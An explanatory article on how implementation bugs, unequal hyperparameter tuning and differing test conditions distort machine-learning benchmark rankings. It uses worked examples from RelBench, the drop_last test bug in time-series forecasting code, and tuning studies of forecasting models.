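# Implementation bugs, unequal tuning and unfair comparisons in machine-learning benchmarks

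## What a benchmark comparison measures and how it goes wrong

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. Computer vision researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in the 2010s, and language model researchers later used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The result is usually a ranking, which influences many decisions, from which methods other researchers build on to what a company tells its shareholders.

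A ranking can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the methods in it. The program that computes the scores may contain an error. One method's developers may have searched much harder for good settings than anyone did for the other methods. Or researchers may have evaluated the methods on somewhat different tests with the same name.

### How researchers make a comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new method for recognizing objects in photographs, A, beats an existing method, B, which is the baseline. The team divides a collection of labelled photographs into three parts. On one part, the training set, each method adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. Each method also has hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody picks before training or testing and that the method does not learn from data. Examples include how large each adjustment should be (the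 learning rate) and how long training should last.

To choose a method's settings, the team trains it several times with different settings, scores each version on the validation set, and keeps the one with the highest score. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings it may try or the amount of computing the search may use. The team uses the test set only after this search, running the chosen version of each method on it once. The evaluation code runs the model, scores its output and records the result, and these final scores go into the ranking.

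*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) spells out the assumption behind choosing settings on validation data. It splits measured accuracy into a part due to the method with its settings and a part due to chance features of one finite dataset. Choosing settings this way works if the real differences between them are larger than the chance differences, which isn't guaranteed.

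With large language models, the team usually skips the training because a company has already done it. The team still has to choose settings such as the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the output, and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and context.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that the ranking of models matters more than their scores. Accuracies mostly fail to carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but in the ImageNet years the order of the models carried over surprisingly well. Hardt does not extend this argument to newer benchmarks that pool many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

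### Three faults in one family of benchmarks

An implementation bug is an error that makes code do something other than what its description says. Tuning is unequal when one method gets a larger search for good settings than another. Test conditions are unequal when methods are tested with different inputs, data or rules. In *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) found all three problems around RelBench, a family of benchmarks for making predictions from relational databases (sets of linked tables, such as a shop's customers, orders and products).

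The second version of RelBench used LightGBM, a popular method for tabular data, as a baseline. On one group of tasks, its published results showed a ROC AUC of 50%, which is no better than guessing. Hayler and colleagues traced this to a bug that gave LightGBM only NaN ("not a number") values as input at test time, so almost any working method would look good in comparison.

RelGNN and RelGT are neural networks that modify the architecture of an older baseline. Their developers tuned them but compared them with published results for the baseline, which nobody had tuned. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from the new architectures and how much from the tuning.

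The test conditions differed in how much history a method could use. RelBench freezes each database at a cut-off date, but some methods, including KumoRFM-2, used everything in the database up to the moment of each prediction. On six of the seven databases this makes no difference, because every prediction falls on the cut-off date. On the seventh, a motor-racing database, the predictions span three to six years. Restricting the same model to the frozen database lowers its ROC AUC by more than ten points on the two classification tasks and raises its error on the regression task by over 40%. Hayler and colleagues regard both rules as valid, but scores obtained under different rules do not belong in the same table.

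Hayler works at Prior Labs, a company whose method ranks first among the uniformly tuned models on the new leaderboard the paper introduces. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and also that the company itself copied other groups' baseline figures in an earlier publication.

### What makes up an observed gap

It helps to write down what a published difference between two methods consists of. Each method's score is its true performance with good settings, minus whatever it lost through poor settings, plus any error in the scoring, plus noise. Subtracting B's score from A's gives:

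observed gap = true gap + (scoring error of A − scoring error of B) + (tuning shortfall of B − tuning shortfall of A) + noise

The true gap between two methods is their average difference in performance over many runs on the same test, when both are implemented correctly and each uses the best settings that an equally large search could find. It applies only to the kind of data in the test. David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) gives an example from a British bank, where a tree-based method at first predicted bad loans better than a simple linear one, but the advantage faded as the customers changed.

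Scoring error is a method's average score in the evaluation as run, minus the average score that correct code would give under the agreed conditions. Bugs and unequal test conditions can both cause it. The LightGBM baseline had a large negative scoring error, and a model with extra years of racing data has a positive one.

A method's tuning shortfall is how much lower it scores because its settings are worse than those the agreed search would have found. B's shortfall widens A's lead, which is why A and B swap places in the formula. If A's developers tuned it fully, the distortion equals what B would have gained from the same search, however much A gained. When Hayler and colleagues tuned all the methods uniformly, RelGNN improved considerably and the older baseline improved less. The missing search had therefore probably lowered the baseline's score by less than RelGNN's improvement would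 suggest, though these runs used only one seed.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as a network's starting values. Runs that differ only in their seed give different scores, and this spread is one part of the noise. Another part comes from which examples are in the test set, and changing the seed does not reveal it. If the team chose in advance which single run to report, the noise in that run's score is zero on average.

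The brackets in the formula contain differences, so an error that affects both methods equally cancels out. Suppose a correct evaluation would give A 80 points and B 78. A bug that lowers both scores by 5 points leaves 75 and 73, so A still leads by 2. If the bug lowers only A's score, the result is 75 against 78, and B leads. This is a ranking reversal, a change in which of two methods scores higher caused by the way they were evaluated. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of how errors pass through selection procedures, makes the same point about leaderboards, that a bias can change the winner if it favors particular models but not if it is the same size for every model.

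An uneven error changes the order only if it favours the weaker method and is larger than the true gap. If the bug had lowered A's score by just 1 point, A would still have led by 79 to 78. This is roughly what happened when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for the smaller image benchmark CIFAR-10. As Fregonara and colleagues summarize that work, accuracies fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, so some models lost more than others, yet the rankings held. Small leads are much more vulnerable, because an error that nobody would notice in the scores can erase a lead of a tenth of a point.

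Even when every method runs through the same code, an error in that code can affect some methods more than others. A program that cuts off each answer after a hundred words can lower the score of a model that writes long answers without affecting one that writes short answers. Models also respond differently to the same test conditions. *SafetyRepro* (2026) examined three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on widely used tests of truthfulness, social bias and similar qualities. On every benchmark, changing the evaluation configuration could reverse which of two models looked safer. In such cases, a claim that one model is safer than another needs to specify the configuration.

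### The best of twenty tries

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose the scores of methods A and B both vary across settings according to a normal distribution with a mean of 75 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. A's developers try 20 randomly chosen settings and report the highest score, but they try only one for B, the baseline. On average, A will appear to lead by about 1.9 points.

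B's expected score is the mean, 75. A's is about 76.87, because the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A also scores higher than B in about 95% of such comparisons, because all 21 draws come from the same curve, each is equally likely to be the highest, and 20 of them are A's.

The advantage grows quickly at first and then slowly:

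| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

A method with 20 tries therefore has an advantage of only a third of a point over an equally good one with 10. Most of the distortion comes from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. The advantage also scales with how much scores vary across settings. If their standard deviation were only 0.2 points, 20 tries would add less than 0.4 points.

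These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the scores follow a normal curve. The tries are not independent when a developer adjusts settings step by step in light of earlier results. The normal curve matters only for the exact numbers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof that the best of several independent scores tends to be higher than a typical one for any distribution with some spread. If F(x) is the chance that one score is at most x, the chance that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1.

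The example also assumes that the developers select and report on the same scores, so what the 1.87-point gap means depends on why the scores vary. If some settings really are better, A's chosen version will score about 76.87 on new data too. That score is accurate, but the comparison is still unfair because B would have reached the same level with the same search. In the formula, the 1.87 points are B's tuning shortfall. If the 20 settings are equally good and the scores differ by luck, as they would if the developers had changed only the seed, A's chosen version will score about 75 on new data. The 1.87 points are then part of the noise, which no longer averages zero once somebody has picked the highest of 20 scores.

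A fresh test set removes the effect of luck but not of unequal tuning, so splitting the data into validation and test sets cannot by itself make a comparison fair. (If one method were tuned on the test set and its rival on validation data, only the first would benefit from luck.) In practice, scores vary because of both luck and real differences. Arbuzov gives a general formula for the overstatement. If half of the variance among the 20 scores is real and half is luck, the formula divides the 1.87 points evenly, so about 0.93 points would remain on new data.

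Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much of a winning score is due to luck. They ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in eight configurations, with or without worked examples in the prompt, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and at two levels of randomness. They scored all eight on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and treated the results as their true accuracies. Then they repeatedly drew 64 of the questions at random and picked the configuration that did best on them. On average, the winner's true accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best configuration, but its score on the 64 questions was 3.09 points above the best configuration's true accuracy, and so about 3.5 points above its own.

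Giving each configuration its own 8 questions instead, again 64 in total, raised the 3.09 points to 18.87. Each score now depended on far fewer questions, and the configurations no longer answered the same ones. A hard set of shared questions tends to lower all eight scores together, so its effect partly cancels out when the scores are compared.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two issues that are mixed together in a reported best score. The first is which configuration did best on these particular test questions. The second is how well a system would do on average on new questions if somebody repeated the same search with the same budget and used whatever configuration it returned. Someone choosing between two methods needs to know the second, and it has to be reported together with the search budget.

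### Earlier warnings

Concerns about tuning predate deep learning. Salzberg (1997) argued in *On Comparing Classifiers* that every adjustment during tuning should count as a separate experiment, so a researcher who tries 10 combinations of settings needs a correspondingly stricter significance test. Salzberg also cited Flexer's survey of 43 neural-network studies in leading journals, which found that only 3 had used separate data for tuning.

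In 2018 two papers applied such complaints to the field as a whole. One was a short position paper by Sculley and colleagues on the lack of empirical rigor. The other was *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, in which Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed the failure to identify where gains come from as one of four bad habits, and said they had fallen into such habits themselves. Their main example was a study by Melis and colleagues, which found that better hyperparameter tuning explained a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to new network architectures. When the models were compared on equal terms, plain LSTMs, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, ranked first.

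## Forecasting test code that discarded the last batch

Long-term forecasting models predict hundreds of future values of a time series, such as the next two weeks of hourly electricity demand. Researchers often build these models from one another's code, much of which descends from the code released with Informer, a 2021 forecasting model. A bug in Informer's test procedure left out the end of the test data, and the amount left out depended on the batch size, a setting that should not affect a test score.

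### From a series to test windows and batches

A forecasting model takes a stretch of past values, called the look-back window, and predicts the values that follow. The number of steps it predicts is the horizon. Researchers split a long series by date, training on the oldest part, validating on the next and testing on the most recent. The test code moves through the test period one step at a time and compares the forecast at each position with the actual values. Each position is one test window, so neighboring windows overlap almost completely.

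ETTh2, one of the most widely used forecasting datasets, contains hourly load and oil temperature readings from an electricity transformer. Its test period is 2,880 hours long. With a horizon of 336 hours (two weeks), the first forecast covers hours 1 to 336 and the last covers hours 2,545 to 2,880, so there are 2,545 test windows. The earliest look-back windows extend into the validation period, which is fair because those values are already known when the forecast is made.

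To save time, the program processes windows in groups called batches. With a batch size of 64, the 2,545 windows fill 39 batches, and 49 windows are left over. PyTorch, the library behind most of this code, has an option called drop_last that, when set to True, discards the incomplete final batch.

Discarding the last batch does little harm during training, because the program shuffles the windows before each pass and so leaves out different ones each time. During testing the windows stay in chronological order, so the program always discards the same 49, from the end of the test period. It gives no warning, and the score it prints looks like the average over the whole test set.

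### How the batch size changed the order of three models

In *TFB*, a benchmark for forecasting methods, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much discarding the last batch affects scores. They tested three models on ETTh2 with drop_last switched on, using six batch sizes. Two of them, PatchTST and FEDformer, are Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The third, DLinear, is a much simpler linear model. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Before training, researchers rescale each variable to have a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, so a model that always predicted the average would have an error of 1 on that data.

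| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

All three models appear to improve as the batches get larger. At batch size 512, the error is lower than on the full test set by 17% for PatchTST, 13% for DLinear and 9% for FEDformer. FEDformer has a lower error than PatchTST at batch sizes of 1 and 32, but a higher one from 64 upward. At 64, the program still tests on 98% of the windows.

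Qiu and colleagues write that discarding windows is inappropriate "unless all methods use the same strategy." This condition seems too weak, because every row of their table uses one batch size for all three models and the winner still depends on the row. The problem gets worse if the batch sizes differ. A paper that tested PatchTST with a batch size of 512 and FEDformer with a batch size of 1 would show PatchTST ahead by 0.064, although it is behind by 0.008 on the full test set.

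### What was in the discarded windows

The order changed because the discarded windows were unusually hard, and harder for PatchTST than for FEDformer. The mean error on them follows from the published figures:

error on discarded windows = (all windows × error on all windows − kept windows × error on kept windows) ÷ number of discarded windows

At a batch size of 64, PatchTST's average error on the 49 discarded windows was (2,545 × 0.4203 − 2,496 × 0.3999) ÷ 49, or about 1.46. The same calculation for FEDformer gives about 0.91. This is about three and a half times PatchTST's overall average error, and a little over twice the overall average for FEDformer.

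Leaving out the 49 windows lowers PatchTST's overall error by 0.0204 and FEDformer's by 0.0098. The difference of 0.0106 is larger than FEDformer's 0.0083 lead on the full test set, so PatchTST moves ahead.

The windows that a small batch size discards are also among those that a larger one discards. Subtracting one row of the table from the next therefore gives the error for successive stretches of the test period:

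| Test windows, in order of time | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Next 256 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Next 128 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Next 64 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| Next 32 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| Last 17 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

All three models do much worse near the end of the test period, where FEDformer does best. PatchTST is better everywhere else. Its forecasts go wrong mainly in the last 241 windows, which together cover only the final 24 days.

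These calculations assume that only the test batch size changed and that the same trained models produced every row. In code descended from Informer, one setting controls the batch size for both training and testing, so changing it and rerunning the whole program would train a new model each time. That is unlikely to have happened here, because the three models show much the same pattern. If retraining had changed a model's average error by just 0.005, the calculated error on the last 17 windows would have shifted by about 0.7.

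The calculations also assume 2,545 windows. If this example's 512-hour look-back windows all had to fit inside the test period, there would be only 2,033. The numbers of discarded windows would stay the same, because 512 is a multiple of every batch size in the table. The errors on the 49 windows would be about 1.25 for PatchTST and 0.81 for FEDformer, but the explanation for the reversal would not change.

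With correct code, FEDformer had the lower error on this test set, but that is weak evidence that it is the better model. The 2,545 windows overlap heavily and cover only eight complete, non-overlapping two-week periods, and FEDformer's lead comes from the last few weeks. With another four months of readings, PatchTST could easily have the lower error.

### Discovery and corrected results

Luke Darlow, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found the bug. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) reports that it was documented in the code repository of FITS, a small forecasting model, and by Qiu and colleagues. The FITS developers also reran their own experiments and those for several competing models.

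Fixing the bug requires setting drop_last to False, but that change alone made some of the inherited code crash. That code stacked the predictions from all batches into one array, which works only if the batches are the same size, so it also had to be changed to concatenate them. The crash may be why the bug lasted so long, since anyone who switched the option off would have seen an error and might have switched it back on.

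Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseTSF*, published results from both before and after the fix. SparseTSF is a forecasting model with fewer than 1,000 parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and its developers used a batch size of 256 on ETTh2 and its sister dataset ETTh1. The table in the main text still has the original results, with a footnote directing readers to the corrected ones in an appendix. On ETTh2, the errors of SparseTSF and two of its strongest competitors changed as follows:

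| Horizon | SparseTSF | FITS | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.267 → 0.294 | 0.274 → 0.272 | 0.274 → 0.274 |
| 192 | 0.314 → 0.339 | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.341 → 0.338 |
| 336 | 0.312 → 0.359 | 0.340 → 0.355 | 0.329 → 0.367 |
| 720 | 0.370 → 0.383 | 0.374 → 0.378 | 0.379 → 0.391 |

Before the fix, SparseTSF had the lowest error at all four horizons. After the fix, FITS had the lowest error at all four, and SparseTSF fell to fourth at the shortest horizon (behind DLinear as well), third at the next, and second at the other two. On ETTh1, SparseTSF stayed first at every horizon, although its error at a horizon of 336 rose from 0.404 to 0.434.

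Lin and colleagues conclude that the corrected results agree with the original ones, because SparseTSF still performs impressively for its size. That is a reasonable claim about a model with so few parameters. But they also state in the paper that SparseTSF ranks in the top two in every scenario, which no longer holds after the fix at the two shorter horizons on ETTh2. In the original table, SparseTSF led the best competitor by 0.004 to 0.019 on the two ETTh datasets. The correction raised its error on ETTh2 by 0.013 to 0.047.

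Not all of the changes in the table come from the bug. Lin and colleagues reran FITS with their own settings and took the other corrected baselines from the FITS developers, who had retrained those models. The FITS developers had also lowered the learning rate for DLinear on ETTh2. DLinear's error there at a horizon of 720 rose from 0.436 to 0.588, and the two tables don't show how much of that increase is due to the missing windows.

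Errors changed less on larger datasets. The number of discarded windows is always smaller than the batch size, and the hourly ETT datasets have only 2,100 to 2,800 test windows, depending on the horizon. The Electricity dataset, which records the consumption of 321 customers, has a longer test period, and its many variables require smaller batches. SparseTSF's error rose by at most 0.005 on Electricity and by at most 0.010 on Traffic, a dataset of road sensor readings.

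The gap between PatchTST and FEDformer differs between papers even when no test windows are missing. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 336, the corrected results in the appendix to *SparseTSF* give an error of 0.367 for PatchTST and 0.508 for FEDformer, while Qiu and colleagues found 0.4203 and 0.4120. The two sets of experiments presumably used different look-back lengths and other settings, and those differences changed the gap much more than the bug did.

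### Repositories that still discard the batch

Many researchers have adopted the fix. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) mentions the problem and sets drop_last to False, and *Aurora* (2025), which introduces a forecasting model trained on many kinds of data, does the same for every baseline.

In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test code in 16 official repositories, which they chose because papers on small and efficient forecasting models often use them for comparison. Nine keep every test window. Another, S-Mamba, has drop_last switched on but tests one window at a time, so it loses nothing. The other six (RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still discard the last batch by default. RLinear's repository has not changed since September 2023, before the bug became known, but Amplifier's was updated as recently as March 2026.

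The audit shows that someone who downloads one of these six programs today and runs it unchanged can get a score that depends on the batch size. The sample is not random, so the rate of about a third may not hold for all forecasting code. It also leaves out LiteMixer and RAYQUAZA, two models that the auditors helped to develop.

xPatch's developers deliberately keep the "drop-last trick" so that their results match published baselines. They explain this in the repository and direct readers to separate results without it. Because the option is documented, it is a test condition rather than a bug in the strict sense, and it needs to be the same for all the models.

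The developers are right that mixing old and new results would be unfair, because a team that fixed the bug only in its own model would be at a disadvantage. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 336, the corrected errors are 0.359 for SparseTSF and 0.367 for PatchTST, so SparseTSF is slightly better. If Lin and colleagues had corrected only their own model, SparseTSF, they would have compared its 0.359 with PatchTST's uncorrected 0.329, and it would have looked clearly worse.

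Keeping the option switched on solves this only if the published baselines lost the same windows, which also requires matching batch sizes. With drop_last on, PatchTST's error in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues was 0.4138 with batches of 32 and 0.3561 with batches of 256. Some published baselines lost no windows. TimesNet, a common one, was tested one window at a time, so its row is identical in both SparseTSF tables. Even when the batch sizes match, the missing windows can favor one model over another, as they favored PatchTST over FEDformer.

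The better solution is to rerun the baselines on the full test set, though this takes more computing, and papers often copy baseline results to avoid retraining the models. For xPatch, the separate results already provide such a comparison, and Ait Yahia and colleagues warn against comparing its default scores with corrected ones from other papers.

### One model, several published sizes

Ait Yahia and colleagues also checked each model's parameter count. Small forecasting models are often promoted mainly for their low count, because a model with a few hundred parameters might run on an electricity meter. The count doesn't depend on test data or randomness, so two papers that describe the same version of a model should report exactly the same number.

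They often do not. The auditors built the models from their official code, counted the parameters, and compared the totals with those in the three papers that introduced the small models SparseTSF, TimeBase and PhaseFormer. The figures below are for the Electricity dataset with a look-back window of 720 hours.

| Model | Paper reporting the size | Horizon | Reported parameters | Count from official code |
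|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | PhaseFormer | 96 | 462 | 11,826 |
| FITS | SparseTSF | 720 | 10,512 | 21,024 |
| FITS | TimeBase | 720 | 133,600 | 21,024 |
| SparseTSF | PhaseFormer | 96 | 4,509 | 145 |
| SparseTSF | SparseTSF | 720 | 925 | 925 |
| TimeBase | PhaseFormer | 96 | 214 | 214 |

The largest reported size for FITS is 289 times the smallest. A longer horizon needs more parameters, but in the official code, extending it from 96 to 720 hours less than doubles the total. Another discrepancy, between 10,512 and 21,024 parameters, comes entirely from how FITS's complex weights are counted. Each has a real and an imaginary part, and the SparseTSF paper counted each weight once where the auditors counted it twice.

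The figure of 462 may come from an unusually small version of FITS. The model converts the look-back window into frequencies, keeps the lowest ones, and uses them to calculate the frequencies of a longer window that includes the forecast. It has one complex weight for each pair of input and output frequencies and one more for each output frequency, so 20 inputs and 22 outputs give 20 × 22 + 22 = 462. If the PhaseFormer paper used this version, the model's inputs left out the daily cycle, which is the 30th frequency in a window of 720 hours, or 30 days. In an experiment by Ait Yahia and colleagues on ETTh1, simple linear models that used 16 or fewer frequencies had an error of 0.71, and one that used 32 had an error of 0.51. In that case, the accuracy that the PhaseFormer paper reported for FITS probably didn't come from a version with 462 parameters.

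These discrepancies are large enough to reverse a ranking by size. According to the PhaseFormer paper, FITS is about a tenth as large as SparseTSF at a horizon of 96. In the official code with its default settings, FITS is about 80 times larger than SparseTSF.

PhaseFormer's size is uncertain too. The paper reports 1,156 parameters on the Traffic dataset, but its developers' released training script for that dataset produces models with about 38,700 or 276,000, depending on the horizon. Ait Yahia and colleagues could not determine which version achieved the published accuracy, and they call this a reproducibility gap, not an error. The size advantage of FITS, SparseTSF and TimeBase over large models is much more certain. At a horizon of 96, all three are at least 75 times smaller than the Transformers in the same comparison, even using the highest candidate parameter count for each.

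## Forecasting models compared with unequal inputs and searches

Even with correct test code, the result of comparing forecasting models depends on their settings, as the conflicting results for PatchTST and FEDformer suggest. Giving every model the same settings can still be unfair, because those settings may suit some models badly. In forecasting, the length of the look-back window is the most troublesome setting.

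### A window of 96 steps

Many forecasting papers use a look-back window of 96 steps for all models. This covers four days of hourly data, but only 16 hours of Weather, a dataset of 21 meteorological variables recorded every ten minutes. On Weather, the input therefore never includes a complete day, and for the first eight hours of the forecast it excludes the reading from the same time on the previous day.

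Short windows are a particular problem for DLinear, a simple linear model. Its developers, Zeng, Chen and colleagues, compared it with the Transformers of the time in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* DLinear separates the window into a smooth trend and a remainder, and calculates each future value as a weighted sum of the past ones. The developers warned that it underfits on windows shorter than 336 steps, meaning it misses patterns it could otherwise learn.

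Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much a hyperparameter search changes a model's error. On the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96, DLinear had a mean squared error of 0.198 with uniform settings and 0.168 after a search, which is 15% lower. Earlier papers had reported about 0.196 and 0.176. DLinear has no adjustable depth or width, so of the settings searched, only the input window and the learning rate could have helped it.

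Even after the search, DLinear still came last of the five models on this task, but only 0.004 behind the next model, iTransformer. iTransformer treats each variable's whole history as one unit and learns relationships between the variables.

The order of DLinear and iTransformer on Weather changes if one of them has a better input window. A table copied from the original papers would put DLinear first, with an average error over four horizons of 0.246 against 0.258 for iTransformer, but DLinear had a longer window than iTransformer's 96 steps. When Brigato and colleagues tuned both models, iTransformer came first, with an error of 0.239 against 0.244.

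### How far the window moves scores

CycleNet, a small model that learns a repeating cycle and forecasts the deviations from it, shows how much a single model's error depends on the window. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the results that its developers had released, covering five seeds and four horizons:

| Dataset | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
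| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |

On Traffic, lengthening the window lowers the error by 0.080. In another paper, the best and worst of six models run on Traffic, all with 720-step windows, differed by only 0.032. On ETTh1, however, CycleNet does best with 336 steps and loses most of the gain at 720.

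Traffic probably needs a long window because road use follows a weekly cycle of 168 hours, which a 96-hour window cannot cover. SparseTSF's results fit this explanation. Its error on Traffic falls from 0.635 to 0.467 when the window grows from 96 to 192 hours, and then only to 0.405 at 720 hours. The test code behind these figures still discarded the last batch, but this made little difference on Traffic.

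Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) found in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that models do not gain equally from a longer input window, so the choice of window can affect their ranking. The researchers ran 20 search trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, with five possible window lengths. A channel-independent model forecasts each variable from its own past, while a channel-dependent one also uses the other variables. Channel-independent models did best with 96 steps in 11% of cases, whereas channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55%. A fixed window of 96 steps therefore tends to favor channel-dependent models.

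The order can also change within a group. Crossformer is a Transformer, and TimeMixer is a model that processes the data at several time resolutions. On the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96, the channel-dependent version of Crossformer beat the channel-dependent version of TimeMixer when both had 96 input steps, but TimeMixer was ahead when both had 336.

Whether a fixed input window is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a new sensor will have only 96 readings when it has to start forecasting, the 96-step limit belongs in the test, and a model that needs more is worse for that job. But the standard datasets hold years of readings, and a model can use more than 96 of them for each forecast. The window length is then a hyperparameter, and the error that DLinear could have avoided with a longer window is due to insufficient tuning.

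### The tuning rules of three forecasting benchmarks

TSLib, a widely used code library and benchmark, gives all models a default input window of 96 steps. Brigato and colleagues point out that this default puts DLinear at a disadvantage that DLinear's own developers had already documented. TSLib's developers also replaced the models' original input and output layers with common ones, aiming for a fair comparison.

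TFB, the benchmark from Qiu and colleagues, starts with the settings in each model's own paper and then tries up to eight configurations per model, with input windows of 96, 336 or 512 steps on most datasets. This avoids the problem with DLinear, but the limit of eight does not equalize the total search. Published settings usually come from the developers' own search, often on the same datasets, so a model whose developers searched more starts with an advantage.

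BasicTS+ trains all models in a common pipeline. Such a pipeline removes many accidental differences in data preparation and scoring, but it does not by itself ensure that the settings suit every model.

Some developers of new models now tune the baselines too. *MSAR* (2026) compares its new model with five baselines, with all six tuned over the same candidate settings, including input windows of 96, 192, 320 and 512 steps. The new model has the lowest average error on three of the four ETT datasets. On the fourth, ETTh2, the best model depends on whether the errors are squared. This is a much better comparison than one with untuned baselines, though the paper reports it for only five of its ten datasets. The choice of candidate settings can still favor some models. CycleNet, for example, did best on Traffic with a window of 720 steps, which is outside the range of this search.

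Some researchers still vary the input window only for their own method. Abdelmalak and colleagues cite the example of IRPA, a forecasting method whose developers tried different windows for it but kept the baselines at 96 steps.

### A uniform search over 14 datasets

For their preprint, Brigato and colleagues tuned five models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, a later Transformer. They used 14 datasets, half of them standard forecasting benchmarks and half from a larger collection that includes brain recordings, rainfall and pedestrian counts. Each search ran 40 trials over four windows (96, 192, 336 or 720 steps), four learning rates, six widths and up to four layers. TimeMixer had fewer options because its larger versions needed too much memory. The team then trained each chosen configuration with three seeds at four horizons.

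With one search per model and dataset, this design gives 2,800 networks for the searches and 840 for the final runs, which matches the reported total of more than 3,500. Each model therefore probably used the same settings for all four horizons on a dataset, even though the best window may depend on how far ahead the model predicts.

The search seems to have been fairly reliable. When the team repeated it for four models on ten datasets, the final errors were similar in most cases. One exception was PatchTST on a Beijing air-quality dataset, where the error depended heavily on the seed. At a horizon of 96, the average error over three seeds was 1.67, while the best seed's error was 0.52.

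After tuning, the five models were almost level. If a study ranks five models from 1 to 5 on each dataset and none is generally better, their average ranks should all be close to 3. The preprint gives average ranks for two error measures, mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE), and for both the average and the best of the three seeds:

| Measure | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
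|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, average seed | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| MSE, best seed | 3.43 | 2.71 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| MAE, average seed | 3.07 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| MAE, best seed | 3.29 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.93 |

Three models tie for first place in the first row, and each of the other rows has a different winner. All four rows come from the same trained networks. But TimeMixer consistently ranked first in the paper that introduced it.

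The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), expands the study to eight models on 14 datasets, with about 5,000 networks trained for the searches. The added models represent other active families of architectures. The paper again concludes that slight changes to the experimental setup or the error measure greatly weaken the case that newly published models are better than older ones.

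### Choosing datasets and horizons

iTransformer's lead in the preprint's simple averages comes almost entirely from one dataset, a set of brain recordings called MotorImagery. Over all 14 datasets, iTransformer has an average MSE of 0.570, and the next-best model, TimeXer, has 0.712. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error is 1.69, while the other four models' errors are between 3.6 and 4.6. Without MotorImagery, iTransformer is still first with 0.483, but TimeXer has 0.486, and DLinear and PatchTST have about 0.505.

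A single failed training run can distort an average even more. TimeMixer's average MSE over all datasets is 2,408. Almost all of that comes from Exchange, a dataset of daily exchange rates, at a horizon of 336 days, where its MSE averaged 134,815 over three seeds but was 1.58 for the best one.

Leaving out one forecast horizon can change which model ranks first. On ETTh2, TimeMixer has the lowest average error over all four horizons, at 0.374, and PatchTST is fourth with 0.379. Without the longest horizon, PatchTST is first with 0.350 and TimeMixer has 0.363. On Exchange, DLinear is fourth over all horizons, but without the 336-day horizon it is first with an average error of 0.297, about half the runner-up's.

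Such large swings are not surprising on Exchange, whose test period of about 1,500 days has room for only two separate forecasts of 720 days. A ranking on Exchange is also a doubtful measure of forecasting skill. At a horizon of 96 days, the five tuned models had errors between 0.093 and 0.107. Ait Yahia and colleagues got 0.081 on the same dataset, under a slightly different protocol, by predicting that the last known value would not change.

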